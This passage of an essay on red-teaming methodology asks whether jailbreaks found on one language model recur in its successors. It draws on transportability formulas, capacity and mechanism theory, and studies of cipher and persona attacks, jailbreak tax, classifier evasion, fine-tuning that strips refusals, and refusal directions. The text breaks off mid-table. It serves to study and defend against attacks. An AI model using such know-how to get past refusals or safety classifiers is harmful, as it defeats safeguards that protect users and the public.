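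The researcher may also have the wrong chain. Doctors once gave certain antiarrhythmic drugs to heart attack patients, reasoning that the drugs would reduce sudden deaths by suppressing extra heartbeats. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those given one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within about ten months, against 1.2% of those given a placebo. Howick and colleagues conclude that the drugs had set off a second, unsuspected mechanism. Comparing two groups of patients at the "extra heartbeats" stage would not have revealed this mechanism, because its fatal effect bypassed that stage.

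Mechanisms can also behave differently outside the laboratory. The herb St John's wort boosts enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but it did not lower patients' androgenic steroid levels in a clinical study, presumably because something in the body compensated. Howick and colleagues therefore think that knowing the mechanism is rarely enough to show that a result will carry over, and is often more useful as a warning that it may not. The drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. Doctors had reason to suspect this risk before anyone died, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have weaker livers. A tester who knows that a successor has entirely new refusal training has similar reason to doubt whether any reassuring result from the old model will carry over.

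In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala (2010) calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, despite its problems, but suggests that some extrapolations may not need process tracing. A long, honestly kept record of which jailbreaks survived earlier updates might support an extrapolation without process tracing.

### Adjusting a result for a known difference

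Comparative process tracing helps a researcher judge whether a result carries over, but it doesn't provide a figure for the target. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show how to calculate one when the relevant difference is known and measurable. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, there is no need to repeat the trial. The researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

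P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is an age group.
- P stands for probabilities in the population that the researchers studied (Los Angeles), and P* for probabilities in the target (New York).
- do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment themselves. This is different from observing people who chose it, since older people may seek treatment more often.
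- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y when researchers treat people in age group z, as measured in Los Angeles.
- P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in age group z.
- Σ_z is an instruction to add up the results for all the age groups.
- P*(y | do(x)) is the prediction, the probability of the outcome if researchers gave the treatment in New York.

Pearl and Bareinboim call a result *transportable* if we can work out its value in the target system from experiments on the source system and observations of the target, without experimenting on the target.

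The same method works for an invented jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in a story. On the source model, the attack succeeds 60% of the time when the model takes the request as fiction and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The source takes the request as fiction in 80% of attempts, and the successor in only 30%. Here x is the attack, y is a harmful answer, and z is whether the model takes the request as fiction. The two success rates are then:

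Source: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

Successor: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

The predicted success rate falls from 50% to 25%. The only new fact the tester needs for this prediction is how often the successor takes the request as fiction. The tester might be able to estimate that from a small sample, for instance by asking the successor to describe the request instead of answering it.

The successor calculation differs from the age formula only in that the attack changes how the model interprets the request, whereas a treatment can't change a patient's age. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar case, in which the treatment affects the disease through a biological marker, z. The weights must then be P*(z | do(x)), which here means how often the successor takes a request as fiction *when someone uses the attack*. If the tester instead used the share of all everyday requests that the successor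 takes as fiction, say 2%, the prediction would be 11%, less than half the correct figure.

### What retraining can break

The prediction of 25% uses the source's 60% and 10% figures, so it assumes that the successor answers requests at the same rates as the old model, both when it takes them as fiction and when it doesn't. Retraining may well break this assumption, since developers retrain models partly to change which requests they answer. If the successor has learned to refuse harmful requests inside stories, and answers only 20% of those it takes as fiction, the true rate is 13%. If retraining has instead made it generally more compliant, so that it answers half of the requests it does *not* take as fiction, the rate is 53%. That is higher than on the source, even though the successor takes far fewer requests as fiction.

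Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible with a *selection diagram*, which draws arrows from causes to effects and adds a marker, S, pointing at each variable that may be determined differently in the two populations. The diagram for the 25% prediction has an S pointing at how the model takes the request and none pointing at whether it answers. Weinberger remarks that the missing markers represent the strongest assumptions in these diagrams. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that takes any selection diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists.

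Which variables need markers depends on how the developer made the successor. If it has the same weights and a new classifier, only the classifier needs a marker. If it has new post-training, at least the refusal step needs one. If it comes from a new pretraining run on different data, the tester may be unable to justify leaving any variable unmarked, and then Pearl and Bareinboim's method can't be used to apply any finding from the source to the successor.

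Even with accurate numbers, a tester can choose the wrong formula. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill, which correlates with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. The Los Angeles result needs no adjustment if New Yorkers have different language skills only because they learn languages earlier in life, but it may need one if the skills differ because New Yorkers are older.

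The invented jailbreak example has the same weakness. Suppose the tester decides whether a model took a request as fiction by checking whether its reply has a narrative tone. A developer who trained the successor to write more drily could cut the measured share of requests taken as fiction from 80% to 30% without affecting refusals, so the success rate would stay at 50%. The tester would get the same measurements if the successor really did take fewer requests as fiction, and would need to know what the retraining changed to decide whether to predict 25% or 50%.

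### An argument for recurrence

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing what might go wrong looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. For a jailbreak, the assumptions behind a prediction of recurrence fit into four premises:

1. The failure on the source model has cause M.
2. The tester knows at which stages of M the successor is likely to differ.
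3. At those stages, the successor matches the source.
4. Nothing new in the successor counteracts M.

If all four are true, the failure should recur in the successor.

To support premise 1, the tester has to experiment on the source, because it isn't enough that successful attempts usually involve stories. If the story is the cause, removing it while leaving the request unchanged should make the attack fail much more often. Even a well-supported cause may not be the only one, as the antiarrhythmic drugs showed.

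Premise 2 depends heavily on what the developer discloses. Someone who knows that the new post-training concentrated on fiction knows to look there, but an outside tester who has only a version number has to guess. For any stage the tester leaves out, the prediction rests on simple induction.

Establishing premise 3 requires some observation of the successor, though less than a full test of the attack. The premise can also be partly true. In the invented case, the successor treats the request as fiction 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the earlier model, so the argument supports predicting that the jailbreak will still work on the successor, but less often.

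The mouse example shows why premise 4 is necessary. Mice convert aflatoxin into the harmful compound faster than rats do, but their detoxification system prevents the harm. A toxicologist who compared only the conversion stage would have wrongly expected mice to be in more danger. Similarly, a new safeguard classifier could block a language model's answer even though the weakness remains in the weights. Premise 4 is hard to establish because the tester must show that something is absent and may not know what to look for.

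Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence for extending a result to new cases, and they fit these premises fairly well. Deliberately varying the attack bears on premise 1, and background knowledge about which differences matter bears on premise 2. Sampling the target directly bears on premises 3 and 4. The fourth kind is replication in new settings, such as another model lineage or a later period. If the reasoning has held up across several earlier updates, there is more reason to trust it for the next one.

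Small doubts about the premises add up. A tester who is 90% sure of premise 1, and 90% sure of each later premise given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Even if a premise is false, the same prompt might still work on the successor for some other reason, so the remaining 34% is not the probability that the jailbreak fails.

### What extrapolation is for when the target can be tested

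Toxicologists can't give people aflatoxin to check the rat results, but a red team can test a new model directly. Once the team has access to version N+1, replaying the old prompt can show that it still works, whether or not the four premises are true. The extrapolator's circle is therefore a temporary problem for much of what testers want to know.

Before a successor exists, its developer can only extrapolate from jailbreaks found on earlier models. At that stage, the developer must decide which weaknesses to address in the next round of training and how much time to set aside for testing afterwards. A prediction that a weakness will probably survive helps with those decisions, even if rerunning the jailbreak on the successor will confirm or refute it a month later.

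Extrapolation also helps testers decide what to try first. LaFollette and Shanks criticize animal experiments but think animals are a good source of hypotheses about humans, as long as researchers then test those hypotheses on humans. The biologist Élie Metchnikoff arrived at his cellular theory of immunity after watching mobile cells digest material in a transparent starfish larva, although those cells work quite differently from the human immune cells the theory concerns. An old jailbreak can likewise give a tester somewhere to start, even if there is little reason to think the successor shares the old model's weakness.

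Direct testing never covers everything. Benoxaprofen passed human trials, but the trials did not cover the elderly patients it later killed. A replay tests particular prompts on a particular checkpoint, so any claim about untried prompts is another extrapolation, though a better-informed one if the tester knows what caused the old failure. In the invented case, a replay might fail because the successor did not treat that particular story as fiction, even though it would still answer 60% of the requests it did treat as fiction. A tester who knew how the attack worked on the source model would suspect this and try other stories. Without that knowledge, the tester might report that the developer had fixed the problem.

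Frequent releases also let testers check their extrapolations in a way that toxicologists rarely can. Before each release, testers can write down which jailbreaks they expect to survive and why, then try every jailbreak on the new model, including those they expect to fail. After several releases, they would have a record of both right and wrong predictions, which LaFollette and Shanks found missing from the case for animal testing.

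## Explaining a failure by the model's capacities

The argument for recurrence assumes that a jailbreak has some cause in the source model. People often describe that cause as a *capacity*, which is something a system can or tends to do under suitable conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. For example, the model can read a cipher, follows instructions closely, or knows the chemistry. A successor can lose a failure even though it usually keeps its predecessor's abilities and adds to them, because a capacity can persist while its effects disappear, and some of the added abilities make the successor harder to jailbreak.

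### Capacities and their effects

Cartwright (1994), in *Nature's capacities and their measurement*, argues that the general causal claims of science ascribe capacities to things. On this view, "aspirin relieves headaches" means that aspirin can relieve them because it is aspirin. It has this capacity in every patient, including those whose headaches persist for some other reason.

A single cause can have two capacities that work against each other. *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, a set of course notes that quotes the book at length, gives the example of contraceptive pills. The pills produce a chemical that can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Depending on the group of women studied, those who take the pill may have more thrombosis than those who don't, less, or the same amount,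 and someone who looked only at the overall rate could miss both capacities. Similarly, training a language model to follow instructions more closely might make it more likely to obey a harmful request inside a story, and also more likely to obey a system prompt that forbids such requests. The jailbreak rate could then stay the same even if both effects were large, because they would cancel out.

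A capacity leads to regular behaviour only in the right setting. Cartwright's chapter *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* describes this setting as a stable arrangement of parts with stable capacities and nothing interfering. For example, two electrons repel each other, but in an apparatus with a suitable magnetic field, the repulsion can set off a motion that ends with them closer together. The electrons still repel each other in that apparatus, but this alone doesn't predict where they will go.

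Cartwright's account leaves open how to explain a capacity. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones and showing how they are organised. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one simple task and they do these tasks in a certain order. The same analysis works for a jailbreak that hides a request in a cipher. The model has to decode the text, go along with the request instead of refusing, work out a correct answer, and write it in a form the attacker can use. A tester can examine each step separately, and a developer can change one without changing the rest.

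### A model that can answer but refuses

It isn't obvious what it means for a language model to be able to do something it nearly always declines to do. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a way of prompting the model, under which an output reliably succeeds at the task if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

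"Trying" in this sense doesn't require intentions, and a tester can check for it by varying the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the tester only rewords the question. A model that follows a user's instruction to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but it would still answer 57 if the numbers changed, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it can add.

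Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about making a dangerous substance. The model refuses 96 of them and answers the other four correctly. If refusals count as failures, it scores 4% and seems to lack the capability. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester leaves out the refusals, because the model wasn't trying, and finds that it got four out of four. They caution against relying on so few attempts, so the tester looks for conditions in which the model tries more often. With a jailbreak, it attempts 90 of the questions and gets 72 right. This 80% success rate is good evidence that the model had the capability even while it was refusing.

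A model that refused perfectly would be a problem for this account. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but they think it would be natural to say that training had removed the ability. They offer a possible fix from the philosophy of human abilities, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. An action is practically available to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to produce it. Under this requirement, a perfect refuser would lack the ability.

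That may be the right answer about the present model, but it loses a distinction that matters for successors. Neither a perfect refuser nor a model that never learned the material would give a harmful answer to any prompt. If the developer retrained each from its base model with weaker refusal training, only the perfect refuser's successor could answer. Harding and Sharadin mention a practical way to tell such models apart. If a little fine-tuning enables a model to perform the task, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

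### Refusal as a mask

Something can be disposed to break even though it is not broken now (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). When a condition stops a disposition or ability from showing without removing it, philosophers say the condition *masks* it. Harding and Sharadin cite the example of a vase in thick bubble wrap. People who can break vases can't break this one while it is wrapped, but they keep their general ability to break vases. Similarly, if a content filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together could not produce one, but the model would keep its general ability to do so.

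Refusal training is less obviously a mask, because it changes the model's weights. Cartwright distinguishes overriding a capacity from changing it, as when an acid and a base neutralise each other. Refusal training might in principle neutralise harmful abilities, but Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think it usually doesn't, at least when developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. This technique changes the model little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Further fine-tuning easily undoes the effect, and suitable prompts get around it.

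In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) "unlocked" 22 models by fine-tuning each one on a mix of nearly 1,500 harmful examples until it stopped refusing. They then used the unlocked models to attack others. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the models everything they could then do. Most of those abilities were probably there already, masked by refusal.

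A successful jailbreak on version N shows that the model can produce a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give, and that refusal fails for that prompt. The ability will probably carry over to version N+1 unless the developer has kept the relevant material out of its training, but the gap in refusal may not. If a tester shows only that the successor still has the dangerous knowledge, that is evidence about the ability and doesn't justify reporting that "the vulnerability persists."

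### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak would matter less if it left the model too impaired to be useful. Researchers call this loss of ability the *jailbreak tax*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it on five of Anthropic's Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards.

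The questions were harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse them. A drop in the score mostly reflected the extra work the jailbreak required, such as decoding the question before answering it. For each jailbreak and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues kept the best result from ten ways of prompting, because a determined attacker would also look for the best one.

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 percentage points. Even with the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without them.

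The tax was higher when the questions required reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended most on recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A jailbreak may therefore barely affect a strong model's ability to give an attacker a fact, but it could greatly reduce the model's ability to carry out a long project.

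One of the 28 jailbreaks came from an automated search for text that gets a request past Anthropic's classifiers. It reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2% at maximum effort. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the deployed classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely did.

These results tell us more about how harmful a jailbreak would be than about whether it will work. If an old jailbreak succeeds on a more capable successor, the attacker will probably get a better answer than the old model gave. The evidence comes only from one developer's models and harmless questions, though Zhu and colleagues expect the general trend to hold for other model families.

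### Do better models have more failures?

The best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work is based on the model's capacities. In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed jailbreaks to two causes. The first is *competing objectives*, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse, and the model follows the instructions. The second is *mismatched generalisation*, where the model can handle kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover, such as text in a cipher.

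Neither cause goes away just because a model becomes more capable. A model that follows instructions more closely may be easier to prompt into violating its safety training, and safety training has more to cover in a model that understands more kinds of input. In 2023, it was therefore reasonable to expect many failures to persist in later models, and some to become more common, unless safety training kept up with their capabilities.

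Later measurements mostly showed the opposite trend. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues in which jailbreaks of the kind people write tended to succeed less often on more capable models. They also cite preliminary evidence that one automated attack works less well on the larger models in a single family. Their own results agree, and they suggest that more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and working out what a user intends.

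Both causes that Wei and colleagues identified can still produce failures. But recognising and declining a harmful request also takes ability, which people who expected more failures overlooked. A new model may understand more of the prompts attackers send, but it may also be better at detecting what they want.

### A cipher attack on three versions

The table illustrates both effects with an invented cipher attack on three versions of an assistant. Each percentage applies only to the attempts that got through the previous step, so multiplying a version's three percentages gives its overall success rate.

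| | Decodes the request | Complies after decoding it | Gives a correct answer after complying | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5% | 90% | 60% | 2.7% |
| Version 2 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 60.8% |
| Version 3 | 95% | 2% | 90% | 1.7% |

Versions 1 and 3 look about equally safe from their overall rates, but version 1 usually can't read the request, while version 3 reads it and refuses. A tester who used version 1's result to predict version 2's would have been wrong by nearly 60 percentage points, even if the developer had done nothing to weaken refusal. Predicting version 3 from version 2 would have been just as inaccurate, although version 3 lost none of the abilities that the attack needs.

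Real models differ in much the same way at the decoding step. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three Claude models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that models answered more accurately when they decoded well. This shows that an attack can be too difficult for a weaker model, but not that the ability emerged within one product line, because Haiku 4.5 isn't an ancestor of Opus 4.5.

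The study provides less evidence about the change from version 2 to version 3, because it measured whether a separate classifier stopped the jailbreaks, not whether the models had learned to refuse requests in cipher. However, fixed encodings almost never succeed against models released in 2026.

The defence also depends on decoding, because a model can't recognise a request as harmful if it can't read it. Version 3 could refuse the request as harmful only because it had kept version 2's ability to read the cipher. A version that refused all unfamiliar text would also stop the attack, but it would refuse harmless puzzles too.

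Persona attacks use ordinary language, so even a weak model can usually understand them. This may be part of why they transfer between models more readily than ciphers do.

### The attacker's abilities matter too

The success of a fresh attack depends on the attacker's abilities as well as the model's. Panfilov and colleagues studied this with more than 600 pairs of language models, in which one model attacked the other. They used four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

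They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and defined the capability gap as:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The gap is zero when the two are equally capable and negative when the target is more capable. The typical relationship across targets was:

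logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The next table applies this formula to some invented scores.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap (δ) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | 62% | 0.90 | 68% |

Suppose version N scores 62% and version N+1 scores 80%. Against an attacker who also scores 62%, the upgrade cuts the predicted success rate from 31% to 9%. Once attackers score 80%, the predicted rate returns to 31% for version N+1 and rises to 68% for version N. So a model can become easier to jailbreak after its release without any change to its weights. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

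The same formula predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. This assumes that the four attack methods remain representative, but people may discover better ones. A model trained specifically to write jailbreaks could also be a stronger attacker than its general test score suggests. Among the models in the study, success as an attacker correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the test, such as psychology, perhaps because persuasion draws on some of the same knowledge.

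A target's safety training can outweigh the capability gap. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to jailbreak than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect unusually heavy safety training was the cause, and Meta's later models returned to the general trend. The formula can't separate the effect of a target's ability from that of its safety training, because the developers of the most capable models may also train them more thoroughly to refuse. A newer model can also be more vulnerable than its predecessor. For example, persuasion worked far more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

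Because these were fresh attacks, the capability gap doesn't predict whether a given old prompt will work on a successor. A prompt that a weak attacker found by luck may keep working, while one that a strong attacker wrote for a specific model may fail on the next.

### Does "jailbreakable" explain anything?

Explaining a failure by a capacity can seem empty. "The model gave a harmful answer because it is jailbreakable" sounds as bad as the explanation given by a doctor in a Molière comedy, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to put people to sleep. Taylor notes in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* that the phrase has become a byword for a failed explanation, although contemporary philosophical work on dispositions seems to permit explanations with a very similar structure.

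Saying that a model failed because it is "jailbreakable" may place the fault in the model rather than in, say, the code that connects it to a classifier, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the next model will do. A capacity explains more when people can identify it without waiting for the effect it is supposed to explain. Cartwright compares electric charge with her own irritability. Physicists can establish that a body is charged without first watching it attract or repel something, whereas the only evidence that someone is irritable may be their irritable behaviour. Being jailbreakable is like irritability in this respect. The ability to read a particular cipher is more like charge, because a tester can check for it by asking the model to decode a harmless recipe.

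Breaking the capacity into simpler ones also helps explain the failure. According to Cummins, such an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, and when the way they are organised accounts for more of the original capacity. The explanation "It is jailbreakable because it is vulnerable to persuasion, and vulnerable to persuasion because persuasive messages work on it" fails this test. Dividing the cipher attack into its four steps does better, because decoding text and knowing biology are quite unlike being jailbreakable, and the attack works only if the steps are combined in the right order.

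A prediction doesn't always need an explanation. In a later paper, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins points out that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and that the explanation didn't improve the predictions. A record of which jailbreaks survived past updates could similarly help predict which will survive the next one, although it may be less reliable than a tide table because models are retrained every few months.

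### When a capacity supports a prediction

The most reliable prediction from a model's capacities is that an attack will fail if it requires an ability the model lacks. If a model can't decode a cipher even when the text is harmless, harmful requests in that cipher won't get useful answers from it. The tester has to look hard for the ability first, since a different prompt might bring it out. The prediction also no longer applies once a successor gains the ability. A developer who finds that version N lacks the ability an attack requires should therefore test that attack again on version N+1.

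Predicting that an attack will succeed is harder. The attack could work if the successor has every ability it needs, but its success rate also depends on how often the model refuses and whether anything blocks the reply, so a tester needs evidence about those too. If version 3's developer had published nothing about its refusal training, the tester would have known that the model could read the cipher but would have had no good reason to choose between success rates of 60% and 2%.

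Cartwright writes that knowledge of capacities "suggests strategies rather than underwriting conclusions". A red team could, for example, check which new kinds of input a successor can interpret and try harmful requests in those forms first, since replaying old jailbreaks would not test those forms.

Two models can also share a capacity but exercise it differently. Cummins describes two machines that multiply, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. Only the second takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. Someone who knew only that both machines can multiply could predict their answers but not how long they would take. Some jailbreaks depend on abilities that most strong models have, such as understanding a story. Others, such as the odd strings of text that automated searches find, may depend on how a particular network processes its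 input, so a successor with all the same abilities might not respond to them.

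## Explaining a failure by the model's parts and their organisation

Models can use the same abilities in different ways, so a tester also needs to know something about the *mechanism* behind a failure, meaning the parts of the model that produce it and how they work together.

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases a chemical that drifts across a gap and binds to receptors on the second cell, which changes that cell's voltage. The cells, the chemical and the receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The organisation includes where the parts are and the order, speed and duration of their activities. If the two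 cells were too far apart, the same parts would not pass on the signal.

Machamer and colleagues think this account goes deeper than one based on capacities. People know aspirin can relieve headaches only because they know it does. An explanation by mechanism describes what happens at each stage, and it has a gap wherever it can't name the activity that leads from one stage to the next, as in "The model read the story and then complied."

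The parts of a language model can be whole layers, patterns of activity within a layer, or attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one place in the text to another. Researchers call a set of parts that work together on a task a *circuit*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, notes that many behaviours come from interactions between parts in different layers, which studying one part at a time would miss.

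### The same parts in a different order

Two hypothetical assistants are built from the same three parts. A decoder turns ciphers into plain text, a checker stops any harmful request it can read, and a writer answers whatever reaches it. The decoder comes before the checker in assistant A and after it in assistant B.

| Request | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in plain text | Refuses | Refuses |
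| Harmless, in cipher | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, in cipher | Refuses | Answers |

A tester who examined the three parts separately would find no difference between the assistants, and both have the same abilities. B is vulnerable only because of the order of its parts. If B were the successor to A, the update would have introduced a jailbreak without making any part worse.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

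When a model refuses a request, much of its network has little to do with the refusal. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) call a part *constitutively relevant* to a behaviour if it belongs to the mechanism responsible for that behaviour. Their example is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Certain touch-sensing neurons are relevant to this movement, but many other parts of the worm are not. They stress that a mechanism is always for something the worm does, not for the worm as a whole. Similarly, refusing a plainly worded request and complying with a persona jailbreak are two behaviours of a model, and their mechanisms may share only some parts.

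Craver's original test for whether a part is relevant to a behaviour, *mutual manipulability*, requires an experimenter to show that changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and that changing the behaviour changes what the part does. Critics objected that the second requirement makes no sense, because the part's activity is included in the behaviour. For example, speaking a sentence doesn't cause someone to speak its first half.

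Craver and colleagues responded by describing the experiments differently. On their revised account, a part is relevant if it lies on a causal path between the input that starts the behaviour and the output that ends it. To show that a component belongs to the refusal mechanism, a researcher would change the request and see whether the component changes, then change the component and see whether the reply changes. A component that is active whenever the model refuses but has no effect on the reply would pass only the first test. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that this revision clears up the confusion. Their dispute is about what it means for parts to make up a behaviour, and the two experiments are informative whichever side is right.

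### What happens inside a model that refuses

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. Researchers often look for a *direction* in these numbers, a pattern that can be present more or less strongly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusal to one such direction in each of the chat models it examined. The models answered harmful requests when this direction was suppressed and refused harmless ones when it was added. If refusal depended only on a single direction, a tester could compare two models by looking for that direction in each.

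Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found a more complicated structure in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they report several directions that control refusal independently of one another, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of 11 kinds of request, including harmful ones, ones too vague to answer and ones beyond the model's abilities. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, typical pairs of directions for these kinds of refusal scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few scored close to 0. Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more often in much the same way, and the refusals differed mainly in style. Joad and colleagues conclude that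 refusals share a core of common features, with more specialised features for particular subjects and styles. This shared core may explain why a single direction had seemed to account for all refusals.

Recognising harm is also partly separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each. They gave models a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though that change makes models refuse ordinary requests. A reader of the paper's online summary asked whether "No" counted as a refusal, since a model that really refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may produce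 the words of a refusal more than a decision to decline.

In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, the middle layers detect harm in much the same way whatever the language of the request, and the late layers produce the refusal. The model can therefore detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse less reliably in one of them. An attacker who switched to that language would be exploiting the connection between detection and refusal, so better harm detection might not help.

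Judging a request harmful and refusing it are separate steps, so new training can change one without the other. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal judgement of harm hardly changed. A successor with new post-training may therefore refuse different requests from its predecessor while still judging the same ones harmful.

Models seem to produce harmful answers through a distinct mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, choosing those that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Jailbreaks then produced far less harmful content, while the model's general abilities stayed largely intact. Weights chosen for their role in writing malware also contributed to hate speech and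 instructions for physical harm. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

Orgad and colleagues caution that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but are far from the whole mechanism, which also depends on the model's general command of language. They also found that the weights are much easier to separate from the rest of the model after safety training. In OLMo 3, which has public checkpoints from successive stages of training, this separation emerged gradually, especially once training used preferences between responses. Post-training therefore seems to teach a model to refuse and also reorganise how it produces harmful answers. If so, two successors built on the same base model could differ in both respects.

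### Do different jailbreaks have the same cause?

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a tester could study a few on version N and predict what would happen to the rest. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found some evidence that they do in one model, Vicuna 13B. For each of 12 types of jailbreak, they measured how it typically changed the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model answered jailbreak prompts that had worked. Subtracting one type's change usually stopped the other types too. At most 35% of these prompts still worked after any of the subtractions, and often none did.

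The control experiments make this less conclusive. A random correction left an average of 79% of the attacks working, but one based on translating requests into Italian, which almost never jailbreaks the model, left only 38% working. Part of the effect may therefore be unrelated to what makes a jailbreak succeed. The same correction could also work against jailbreaks with different causes, just as painkillers relieve headaches with different causes. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, many different directions could push a model towards refusing. Ball and colleagues themselves found that some jailbreaks reduced the model's perception of harm much more than others did, which they took as a sign of more than one mechanism.

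In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and five open-weight models. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether a jailbreak will work. For attack methods included in their training, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. For a method left out of their training, they were typically right less than 70% of the time and often did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes transferred better.

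Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. Alternatively, the probes may have partly learned to recognise attack methods. Some methods work far more often than others, so a probe could do well by identifying the method and predicting its usual result, which wouldn't help with a new method. The probes did detect something that affects the outcome, because using them to change the models' activations made the models more or less likely to comply. This doesn't rule out a further cause that the methods share.

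These two studies are easier to reconcile if different jailbreaks interfere with different steps of one process. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack using the directions for harmfulness and refusal. The last column of the table lists changes to a successor that might help, inferred from those results.

| Kind of attack | Signal that the request is harmful | Signal to refuse | A change that might stop it |
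|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | A stronger link from recognising harm to refusing |
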